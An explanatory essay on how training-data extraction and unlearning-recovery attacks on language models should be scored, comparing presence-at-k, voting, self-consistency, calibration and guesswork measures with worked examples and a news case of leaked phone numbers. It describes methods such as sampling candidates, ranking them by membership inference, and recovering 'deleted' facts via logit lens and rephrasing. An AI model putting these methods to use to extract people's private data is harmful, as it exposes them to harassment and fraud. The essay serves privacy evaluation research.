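# Counting leaks only when the attacker can tell which extracted answer is true

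## What an extraction attack returns, and what counts as a leak

In a training-data extraction attack, someone queries a language model to recover pieces of the text it was trained on. The target may be a private person's address, a passage from a copyrighted book, or dangerous technical knowledge. Attackers can similarly use published statistical tables to reconstruct the individual records behind them. Such attacks often return several possible answers, at most one of which is true. Researchers disagree about how to score that outcome: some count a leak whenever the true answer is among those returned, while others count one only if the attacker can tell which answer is true.

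Suppose somebody asks a chatbot 20 times for the phone number of a named private person. If the chatbot gives 12 different numbers, and one of them is right, what has leaked?

Researchers disagree about whether a phone number has leaked when an attack returns it in a list of candidates. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that it has, writing that a number leaked among ten candidates is "hardly a guarantee of privacy". Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, object that earlier attacks return sets of candidates without identifying the true one. They want estimates of leakage to reflect how accurately an attacker can pick out the true answer.

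It is not obvious who is right. A list of 12 that contains the right eight-digit number narrows the search from a hundred million possibilities to 12. But an attacker who picks from the list at random will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The answer depends largely on what the attacker can do with the list (dialling 12 numbers takes little work) and on whether anything about how the model produced the numbers distinguishes the true one.

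### How one question gets 12 answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. A decoding method then turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeating a prompt can give different outputs.

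Greedy decoding can miss the most likely continuation. Suppose phone numbers had two digits, and the model gives the first digit 4 a probability of 0.5 and the first digit 7 a probability of 0.4. After a 4, it spreads its probability almost evenly over the ten digits, so each number starting with 4 has a probability of about 0.05. After a 7, it gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9, so 73 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with 4 and so never produces 73, although 73 is about seven times as likely as any number starting with 4. Sampling produces 73 in about one try out of three.

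The same thing happens with real text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) examines the 50-token ending of one training passage. The model ranks the correct token first for the first 36 tokens. It ranks the 37th correct token second, so greedy decoding picks a different token and departs from the passage. All the remaining correct tokens rank first again, so a sampler needs to pick a second-ranked token only once to reproduce the whole ending, which it does in about one try in six.

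Users and developers can adjust how random the sampling is. A higher "temperature" flattens the probabilities and makes the output more varied, while lowering it towards zero brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. "Top-k" sampling restricts each draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and "top-p" sampling restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Getting 12 different numbers in 20 tries therefore depends partly on the settings. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot would have given the same number 20 times, and if that number were wrong, a tester would have recorded no leak.

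### Memorised text and invented text

Researchers say that a model has memorised a text when it can be made to reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defined a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation of that length. Searching every long continuation is infeasible, so they allowed an ordinary decoding method, such as greedy decoding, to stand in for the search. Much harmless knowledge passes this test. For example, when they prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a San Francisco street address, it supplied a correct zip code for the city. They were worried about text that appears in only a handful of training documents, such as one person's contact details, because a model generally has no need for it.

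Researchers usually measure extraction by splitting a passage from the training data in two, giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the ending. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes this as the typical protocol, which often requires a match of 50 consecutive tokens. Only someone who already has the passage can run this check.

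Without the passage, it can be hard to tell whether an output comes from memory. Between August and October 2026, a Spanish engineer identified only as Fernando received at least eight calls and messages meant for pharmacies, shops and other businesses. In most of the cases he could trace, Google's Gemini Flash had given out his personal number as the business's contact, and in one case OpenAI's ChatGPT had. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, which summarises a report in *El País*, experts disagree about why. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial web pages that ended up in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia suggests that the models may have made it up, since they don't produce digits perfectly at random and can repeat some combinations.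 Google also attributed the error to a possible hallucination, meaning output with no basis in fact.

If Hernández-Orallo is right, a model can give out a living person's number without any record of it. Either way, the chatbot's answer was false, because the real number it gave belonged to none of those businesses. The people who contacted Fernando could not tell this from the chatbot's reply and found out when he answered.

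### Generating candidates and choosing among them

An extraction attack has two steps. In the phone example, the attacker first generates candidates by asking 20 times, then decides which of the 12 numbers to believe. The attack fails at the first step if the true number never comes up, and at the second if the number comes up but the attacker can't tell it from the others.

An attack's candidate set is the set of answers it returns for one question, and its budget, k, is the number of samples or guesses it may use (Patil and colleagues write B). In the phone example, k is 20 and the candidate set contains 12 distinct numbers. Selection ability is the attacker's skill at picking the true answer out of the candidate set without being told which one it is.

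To attack GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues first had the model generate a large and varied set of text. They then ranked the text with several scores, most of which compared the probability GPT-2 assigned to it with the probability another model assigned. Text that was unusually likely under GPT-2 by comparison ranked highest, as probably memorised. They were looking for any training text rather than a particular passage.

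An attacker who wants a particular secret has a harder task. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The attacker already has the true beginning of a passage, generates a set of possible endings (20 in the paper's basic set-up), scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the ending.

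Agreement between samples can also serve as a signal of memorization. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked Evo 2, a model that writes DNA sequences. They gave it short stretches of DNA, sampled up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters for each, and kept groups of nearly identical continuations, because independent samples are unlikely to produce the same long sequence unless the model is reproducing something. But as they point out, genomes are full of repetitive stretches and related species share long segments, so samples can agree without memorization. Sampled phone numbers could also agree for this reason if Hernández-Orallo's suspicion about recurring digits is correct.

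Many of the scores used to choose among candidates come from membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A common clue is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. Membership can itself be sensitive, since showing that a patient's record was used to train a model for diagnosing a disease reveals something about the patient. Membership inference differs from extraction because it tests a text the attacker already has, while extraction has to produce the text. In an attack that combines the two, the model generates the candidates and membership inference ranks them.

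Even a perfect ranking of this kind would not be enough to identify the correct number in the phone example. Several of the 12 numbers might well have been in the training data as other people's numbers. Membership inference can suggest that the model memorized a string of digits, but linking that string to the right name requires further evidence.

### The evaluator has the answer key

Researchers who score an attack know the right answer or can look it up. In the phone example, an evaluator who has the true number can find it in the list within seconds, while the attacker has the same list but no true number to compare it with.

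Papers on extraction usually state that the attacker cannot check candidates against the training data. Mao and colleagues split a portion of the training data in two, drew their prompts from one part and kept the other out of the attack. They compared the attack's candidates with the held-back part only after the attack had selected them, and they stress that the adversary cannot make that comparison. Al Sahili and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can see the model's outputs and their probabilities but not the training data. Even an attacker with full access to the model's internals, as in *AttenMIA* (2026), still has to rank the outputs by how likely they are to be training text. With GPT-2, even the researchers could not check their candidates at first, because OpenAI had never released the training data. Carlini and colleagues needed the model's creators to help confirm which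 candidates were genuine.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) samples k responses to a question, compares each with the known correct answer, and records the expected score of the most revealing one. This is a sensible way to test whether the model can still produce the information, but it uses the correct answer to find the most revealing response. A real attacker could identify that response only with a verifier, meaning something outside the model that shows whether a candidate is true, such as a login page or a person who answers the phone. Hayes and colleagues describe a set of n outputs as an "anonymity set" in which the true training example can be hidden, but they also point out that attackers can check phone and credit card numbers by outside means.

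### Models made to forget

Much of the dispute concerns unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives out chosen information. One motive is legal, because Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) counts this among the rights that people exercise most often. France's data protection authority, CNIL, applies it to AI directly. Under its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, people must be able to use their rights over training datasets and AI models, unless the model counts as anonymous. Petrini says Fernando could make such a request to Google and OpenAI. But a language model has no row to delete, as a database does, and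 Patil and colleagues remark that it is not even well defined what deletion from a model means.

Safety is another motive for removing knowledge from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that removing the knowledge is more reliable, since a model without it can give little help even to a user who gets past the refusal.

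The sure way to remove a text's influence from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without that text. Retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing model. The natural way to test whether an adjustment worked is to compare the adjusted model with a reference model retrained without the text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as an unlearned model that behaves like the retrained one on any text and by any measure. Its tests include membership inference, because a model can stop repeating a text and still show signs of having trained on it. An unlearning method can even overshoot and make the model predict the text abnormally badly, which also reveals that the text was in the training data.

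Candidate lists need to be compared with a reference model's because a model that has never seen a person's details will usually still name a birthplace when asked. If it is asked many times, it may name the right one by luck. A true answer on an unlearned model's list is therefore weak evidence of a leak until someone has checked how often the reference model's list contains it too.

Three test sets supply most of the evidence on unlearned models:

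- **TOFU**, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must then forget.
- **MUSE-News**, the news half of the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses BBC articles collected after August 2023 and questions about what they report.
- **WMDP**, by Li and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

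The invented authors make the experiment clean because the model can't have learned about them from any other source. The reference model also takes little compute to make, because the researchers only need to fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) on the authors that don't have to be forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues had retrained models to compare against for TOFU and MUSE, but not for WMDP. WMDP is also unusual because each question comes with four options, one of them correct, so the candidate set is complete before the model is queried, and only the choice among the options is left to test.

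## Five ways of counting leaks, compared on one example

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a person's city of birth 20 times, in separate conversations. Each time, the chatbot names the true city with probability 0.10. Whether this counts as a leak depends on which of the five counting methods the evaluator uses.

| Way of counting | What counts as a leak | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | The one answer the attacker settles on is true | share of questions on which the chosen answer equals c |
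| Presence at k | The true answer appears anywhere among k candidates | 1 − (1 − p)^k, for independent samples |
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer is true | choose the answer a with the largest n(a) |
| Self-consistency | The answer that most often comes up by different routes is true | choose the answer a with the largest n(a), added up over routes |
| Calibrated ranking | An answer that the attacker decides to act on is true | act on a only if q(a) exceeds a threshold |

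Here c is the true answer, p is the chance that one sample gives it, n(a) is the number of samples that give the answer a, and q(a) is the attacker's estimate of the probability that a is true. Majority vote, self-consistency and calibrated ranking are rules for choosing one answer, so each has its own single-answer accuracy. A single-answer accuracy figure means little unless the evaluator also states the rule.

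### Presence and a random pick

One sample misses the true city with probability 0.90, so 20 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.90^20, or about 0.12. The true city therefore appears at least once with probability 0.88. More samples can only raise this figure: presence is 0.65 at k = 10 and 0.995 at k = 50. (The leak@k score of Reisizadeh and colleagues applies the same idea to graded answers.)

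An attacker who picks one of the 20 samples at random does no better than one who asks once. Every sample has the same 0.10 chance of being true, so the pick is right 10% of the time whatever k is. Two evaluators could correctly report leak rates of 88% and 10% from the same 20 answers.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting p averaged over many people into the formula overstates presence whenever p differs between questions. Suppose the chatbot names the true city with probability 0.20 for half the people in a test and never names it for the other half. The average p is still 0.10, but presence at 20 is about 0.49 instead of the 0.88 that the formula gives for that average, because extra samples add nothing for people whose city the chatbot never names.

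### Two cases with the same presence

Presence depends only on how often the true answer comes up, while a vote also depends on how the model distributes its errors. In case A, the chatbot names one false city with probability 0.30 (perhaps the person grew up there) and 30 other false cities with probability 0.02 each. In case B, it names 45 false cities with probability 0.02 each.

| | Case A: one popular error | Case B: scattered errors |
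|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true city | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most likely false city | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Random pick is true | 10% | 10% |
| Presence at 20 | 88% | 88% |
| Vote is true, 20 samples | about 6% | about 36% |
| Vote is true, 200 samples | almost never | about 99% |

(The vote figures assume that the attacker breaks ties at random.)

In case A, voting is worse than picking at random, and it gets worse with more samples. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share approaches the probability the model assigns to it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Bay and Yearick prove this in general. On any one question, the vote's accuracy tends to 1 if the most likely answer is true and to 0 if it is false. Presence tends to 1 either way, as long as the model sometimes gives the true answer.

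In case B, the vote identifies the true city, but only with many samples. In 20 samples, the true city appears twice on average, and a few of the 45 false cities usually appear twice as well. In 200 samples, the true city gets about 20 votes, while a typical false city gets about four. A tenth of the votes is enough to win because the true city only needs more votes than any single false city.

Most measurements of this gap come from mathematics problems, where answers are easy to mark. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model for each of 500 competition problems. The correct answer appeared among the samples for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45%, and taking more than 64 samples hardly changed the vote's accuracy. More than half of the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes were like case B, where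 the correct answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong votes were spread over different answers. For a larger Llama model on grade-school problems, the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples reached 1.00 after 10,000 samples, while the share the vote got right levelled off at 0.87.

The gap was therefore 43 percentage points for one pair of model and test and 13 for another, so an evaluator can't work out the vote's accuracy from presence alone. Case A also occurs with few samples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) took nine samples per problem from each of two models. On 6.6% of the problems, for both models, the correct answer came up at least once but a wrong answer came up more often.

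### Self-consistency

Self-consistency began as a way to make language models better at reasoning questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning and took the most common final answer, whereas the usual practice was to take one greedy output.

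In one example from Wang and colleagues, the problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. In the greedy output, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and calculated 45 − 20 = 25. They hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to arrive at the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. On a set of grade-school problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

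Self-consistency takes an ordinary majority vote, but over samples that each use fresh reasoning or a reworded question, so an answer has to keep coming up across these variations to win. When an attacker instead repeats one short question and the model answers without reasoning first, the samples only measure how much probability the model gives each answer under that wording, and taking more samples only makes the measurement more precise.

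This can help the attacker identify the true city in case A. Suppose the false city's probability of 0.30 comes from a quirk of one wording, and the chatbot never names that city under four other wordings. Averaged over all five, the false city's probability is 0.06. If the true city keeps its probability of 0.10 under every wording, it now leads. But if the chatbot has learned the wrong birthplace from a news article, it may name the same false city under every wording, and the agreement would not show that the answer is true.

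It is also unclear how much changing the wording helps by itself. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote among the greedy outputs. For one model, this raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas sampling 40 chains of reasoning raised it to 27.7%. A birthplace usually can't be worked out by reasoning, so an attacker who wants one may have to rely on varying the prompt, which produced the smaller gain.

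The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker can treat strong agreement as a sign that an answer is true. Wang and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together on their grade-school problems, and suggested using low agreement as a warning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) later tested small models on hard science questions and found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the spread of the model's token probabilities could show which questions were worth a vote.

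Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore moves a model from case B towards case A and makes agreement weaker evidence. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. A higher probability assigned to an answer sometimes predicted that it was correct with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on.

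### What a blind guesser would achieve

Someone who knows nothing about a person can still guess their birthplace, because many people come from a few large cities. Suppose such a guesser names cities at random and is right with probability 0.05 per try. The chance of at least one hit in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or 0.64. This is the blind-guess baseline, the success an attacker would have with the same number of guesses but no access to the secret or to a model trained on it. The chatbot raised the attacker's chance from 0.64 to 0.88, so an evaluator who reports only the 0.88 credits the model with hits that blind guessing would have produced anyway.

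Allowing more guesses can hide a leak of this kind. With one guess, the chatbot doubles the attacker's chance, from 0.05 to 0.10. With 100 guesses, the chance is 0.994 for blind guessing and above 0.999 with the chatbot, so presence barely distinguishes a chatbot that leaks information from blind guessing.

The baseline also depends on the blind guesser's strategy, because guessing a different city each time gives a better chance of including the right one. *Evaluating Multiple Guesses by an Adversary via a Tunable Loss Function* (Kurri, Kosut and Sankar, 2021) studies an attacker with a fixed number of tries, such as someone who can enter several passwords before the system locks them out. The best strategy is to guess the k most likely values, which succeeds with probability p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ. If 20 cities each had probability 0.05, 20 different guesses would always include the right one,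 beating the chatbot's 0.88. For a random eight-digit phone number, 20 different blind guesses would succeed only 20 times in a hundred million, so a presence of 88% would be almost entirely due to the model.

For unlearned models, the retrained reference model can provide the baseline. But its samples repeat, so this baseline can be lower than what the best k different guesses would achieve.

### Guesswork and worst-case leakage

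Researchers in information theory worked on guessing attacks long before language models, and they often let the attacker continue until a guess succeeds. Guesswork is the smallest expected number of guesses this takes. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, describe an attacker who asks "Is X = x?" for one value after another until the answer is yes. The best order runs from the most likely value to the least likely, which gives

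guesswork = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

If the true phone number is among the 12 from the previous section and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the attacker needs 6.5 calls on average to find it. Someone guessing eight-digit numbers blindly would need about 50 million calls.

Yes-or-no answers also remove most of the difference between cases A and B. Suppose an attacker has drawn enough samples to rank the cities correctly and tries them in that order. This attacker finds the true city on the second guess in case A, where a popular wrong answer makes the vote fail, and on the first guess in case B.

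Repeated sampling without a list is less efficient. It matches what Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran call oblivious or memoryless guessing, in which the guesser doesn't keep track of earlier guesses. With p = 0.10, the true city takes ten samples on average to come up in both cases.

*Measuring Information Leakage in Non-stochastic Brute-Force Guessing* (Ding and Farokhi, 2021) compares the largest number of trials an attacker might need before and after seeing the released data, without using probabilities. For the phone numbers, the ratio is a hundred million to 12, so by this measure a list of 12 leaks about 23 of the 26.6 bits in an eight-digit number. The paper explicitly assumes that the attacker has an oracle, meaning a perfect verifier.

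An average number of guesses can mislead, however. Suppose a faulty system publishes a person's phone number half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected number of guesses falls from about 50 million to about 25 million, which looks like a mild weakening, although half of the people have lost their secret completely. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reject expected guesses for this reason, since they can make an obviously insecure system look secure. Their alternative, maximal leakage, looks at the chance of success:

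maximal leakage = the logarithm of the largest possible value of (chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output) ÷ (chance of the best blind guess).

"Largest possible" means the largest over every secret that depends on the protected data, because a designer can't know which one an attacker will want. If the largest ratio is 4, any secret that a blind guesser gets right once in 10,000 tries is guaranteed to become at most four times as easy to guess.

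K-maximal leakage extends this to k guesses. The top of the ratio becomes the chance that at least one of k guesses is right after seeing the output, and the bottom becomes the chance that one of the best k blind guesses is right. Issa and colleagues prove that the result is the same for every k. If a secret has a huge number of equally likely values, k guesses make a blind hit k times as likely and can do the same for a hit after seeing the output, so k cancels. The measure takes the worst case over all secrets, and these always include one fine-grained enough for this to happen.

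By the theorem, a limit on the ratio for an attacker with one guess also holds for an attacker with 20, when each is compared with a blind guesser who has the same number of tries. This answers a fair worry about presence at k, that limiting leakage for one guess guarantees nothing about an attacker with 20.

k can still matter. The attacker's chance of success rises with k because the blind guesser's chance rises. The theorem concerns only the worst secret, and for a particular secret the ratio can change with k. In the birthplace example, sampling the chatbot is twice as good as random blind guessing with one try and about 1.4 times as good with 20. Issa and colleagues also assume that the attacker can verify a guess, for example by trying to log in with it, so the theorem does not apply to an attacker who has 20 unverified candidates and must choose one.

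Maximal leakage is also hard to calculate, because it requires the probability of every possible output given every possible value of the data. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate it from data grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for a language model. Evaluators of language models can therefore only compare particular attacks against particular baselines.

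### When an attacker should act

Attackers who don't have to use every answer can act on the promising ones and drop the rest. Let q be the probability that a candidate is true, G the gain from acting on a true answer and L the loss from acting on a false one. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Acting is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when q(G + L) is greater than L. The attacker should therefore act when

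q > L / (G + L).

A scam caller who gains 100 from a right number and loses 1 on a wrong one should call any number with a better than 1% chance of being right. Even the random pick from the chatbot's answers has a 10% chance, so this caller should try it. If a wrong answer instead locks an account and alerts its owner, and the attacker loses nine times what a right answer would bring, the threshold is 90%.

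In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general version of the rule for automatic classifiers, with a separate cost for each combination of decision and truth. The rule can justify acting against the more likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring outcomes from different baselines. The rule above scores a missed secret as zero, so also subtracting the gain the attacker missed would count it twice.

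*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to exams for AI systems. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 for t = 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know".

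Single-answer accuracy can give a higher score to an attack whose answers are less useful to the attacker. Suppose one attacker identifies the birthplaces of five people out of 100 with certainty and gives no answer for the others, while a second answers for all 100 and is right about a random ten. The first scores 5% and the second 10%, but the first can safely use all five answers, while the second doesn't know which ten are right.

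### How well a score separates true answers from false ones

To give credit for caution, an evaluator needs to see how the results change as the attacker becomes more or less selective. Suppose an attack returns 20 different candidates for each of 1,000 people, and exactly one candidate in each list is true. That makes 1,000 true candidates and 19,000 false ones. The attack scores every candidate, and the attacker accepts those that score above a threshold.

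| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True candidates accepted | 45 | 500 |
| False candidates accepted | 5 | 1,500 |
| Precision (share of accepted candidates that are true) | 90% | 25% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate (share of true candidates accepted) | 4.5% | 50% |
| False-positive rate (share of false candidates accepted) | 0.03% | 7.9% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The same attack can look very different on the two curves. With 19 false candidates for every true one, three out of four accepted answers are wrong even at a false-positive rate of 7.9%. *ChainUQ* (2026) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve is particularly informative when right and wrong answers are so unequal in number.

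The most common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that confidence would prove an answer correct only if AUROC were exactly 1. If AUROC is 0.95 within each list of 20, the true candidate beats each of its 19 rivals with probability 0.95, so on average about one false candidate still ranks above it.

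An average over all thresholds can also hide the part of the curve that an attacker would use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and tosses a coin for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a reason to worry.

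One real example is a simple attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Its successes came from recognising images that had not been in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the low-loss attack identified no members. They add that false positives directly make membership inference less useful in an extraction attack, whereas a missed member only means some data stays hidden. *ImpMIA* (2025) found the same problem when comparing two attacks that both had an AUROC of about 0.81. At a very low false-positive rate, one found 2.76% of the members and the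 other found far fewer.

They prefer these rates to precision because the rates don't depend on how common members are, which an attacker often doesn't know. That makes sense for comparing attacks. But someone deciding whether to act on a candidate needs to know how likely it is to be true, which depends on how many false candidates are mixed in with the true ones.

### Why a good order is not enough

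The rule for acting compares q with a threshold, so the attacker needs a score that works as a probability. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the candidates that receive 0.7 are true, and so on for every other value. AUROC can't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount and keeps the same AUROC. If that amount were 0.2, an attacker with a threshold of 0.8 would act on candidates that had only a 0.6 chance of being true, and would lose on average.

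Calibration without a good order is just as unhelpful. If an attacker gave every candidate in a list of 20 a probability of 0.05, and each list contained one true answer, the probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the attacker tell which answer was true. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) makes this point about expected calibration error, a common measure that groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of true answers from false ones.

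Vote shares used in place of probabilities need not match the real chance of being right, and with 20 samples they can change only in steps of 0.05. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats them as a coarse agreement statistic and evaluates them only by how well they rank answers.

The shares can even rank a false answer above a true one. Suppose an attacker targets many people, half of them like case A and half like case B, and draws enough samples for the shares to settle. The winning city has a share of about 0.30 in case A, where it is false, and about 0.10 in case B, where it is true. If the attacker trusts only the high shares, every answer they act on will be wrong.

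An attacker who already knows the answers for some people can correct for this by checking how often each score was right for them, then using those rates to convert scores into probabilities for everyone else. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan similarly recommends keeping their ranking and finding the right threshold by experiment.

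The correction carries over to new lists only if true answers are as common in them as in the calibration set. Suppose the attacker calibrates a score on a set in which half the candidates are true, and nine candidates that score 0.9 are true for every one that is false. For lists with one true candidate and 19 false ones, Elkan's formula for a change in base rate divides those odds by 19. That leaves nine true candidates for every 19 false ones, so a candidate that scored 0.9 has about a 0.32 chance of being true.

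## When an attacker can check answers: the argument for counting any hit

An attacker who can test every candidate doesn't need a score to rank them. If a login page accepts the ninth password on a list, it doesn't matter that the attacker couldn't tell beforehand which one was right. Patil and colleagues rely on cases like this when they count a leak whenever the correct answer appears anywhere in a list of k candidates.

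They defend this way of counting with three scenarios, which they call password attempts, parallel pursuit and verification by the data owner. The scenarios differ in how the attacker checks answers and how long the list can be.

### Three scenarios

In the password scenario, the attacker doesn't know the secret but can check k guesses. The verifier is the service that holds the account, and it limits k by allowing only so many wrong guesses. If an account locks after five wrong passwords and the attacker has 20 candidates in no particular order, the attacker reaches the true password only one time in four, even when it is on the list. Presence at 20 therefore overstates the danger fourfold. A thief who has copied the file of scrambled passwords can test guesses without any lockout, so k can run into the billions. But with that many guesses, the thief could find many people's passwords without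 help from a language model.

In parallel pursuit, the attacker acts on every candidate and may never learn which was true. Patil and colleagues give the example of an attacker who harasses someone through several possible email addresses. The attacker needs no verifier, and a wrong address wastes only one message, so even unlikely candidates are worth trying and k could reach the hundreds. Parallel pursuit fails when acting on false candidates spoils the attack, as when a blackmailer accuses someone of 20 different affairs and so reveals that he doesn't know about any of them.

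In the data-owner scenario, the "attacker" is the person the data describes, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants it removed. Someone who asked a developer to delete their work address could reasonably complain if a simple procedure still produced a short list containing it. The owner can recognize the right answer and loses nothing by checking wrong ones, so the scenario puts no limit on k. That is a weakness, because a list of every address in town also contains the right one. The complaint is fair only if the list beats the blind-guess baseline. Still, this scenario fits a right to erasure best, because that right concerns whether the model still holds the data, no matter how hard it would be for a thief to use.

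### The same leak for different attackers

Computer scientists who study information flow have a way of writing such differences down. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, have the evaluator specify a gain function g(w, x), which gives the attacker's benefit from taking action w when the secret is x. The threat to the secret is the expected gain from the best action:

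V = the maximum over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

Here p(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to x. For an attacker with k free tries, w is a set of k guesses, and g is 1 if the set contains x and 0 otherwise. V is the highest presence at k the attacker can achieve. With k = 1, it is the highest single-answer accuracy. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) uses the same framework and adds that an attacker may value some secrets more than others, which requires a different gain function.

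The choice of gain function can reverse a comparison between two systems. For example, two systems might each hold a random 64-bit number. One always publishes all but the last three bits, which leaves eight candidates. The other publishes the whole number one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. An attacker with a single guess succeeds one time in eight against either system.

With eight tries and no penalty for wrong guesses, the attacker always breaks the first system but breaks the second only about one time in eight. If a wrong guess carries a heavy penalty and the attacker may decline to guess, the second system is more dangerous. Its attacker can see when the whole number is there and guesses only then, while an attacker facing the first system's eight equally likely candidates would do better not to guess. Presence at 8 therefore ranks the two systems correctly when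 the login page allows eight tries without penalty, but wrongly when mistakes are heavily penalized.

### Facts deleted from GPT-J

Patil and colleagues tested their definition on model editing, a set of methods that change a few of a model's weights to change its answer to one question. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They chose short facts that GPT-J already stated correctly, such as the country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. They took 587 from a collection called CounterFact and 454 from another called zsRE. In the main test, they used an editing method called ROME to train GPT-J to answer the CounterFact questions with the meaningless reply "dummy".

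They then tried to get the answers back. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the logit lens converts the state after any layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers before disappearing at the end. The Probability Delta attack collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most sharply from one layer to the next. It requires access to the model's weights. An outsider can use the rephrasing attack, which needs only the model's replies. It takes five samples for each of four rewordings of the question, giving 20 candidates.

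| Attack on the "deleted" facts | Budget | True answer on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Probability Delta | 1 | 18% |
| Probability Delta | 20 | 38% |
| Rephrasing | 20 | up to 29% |

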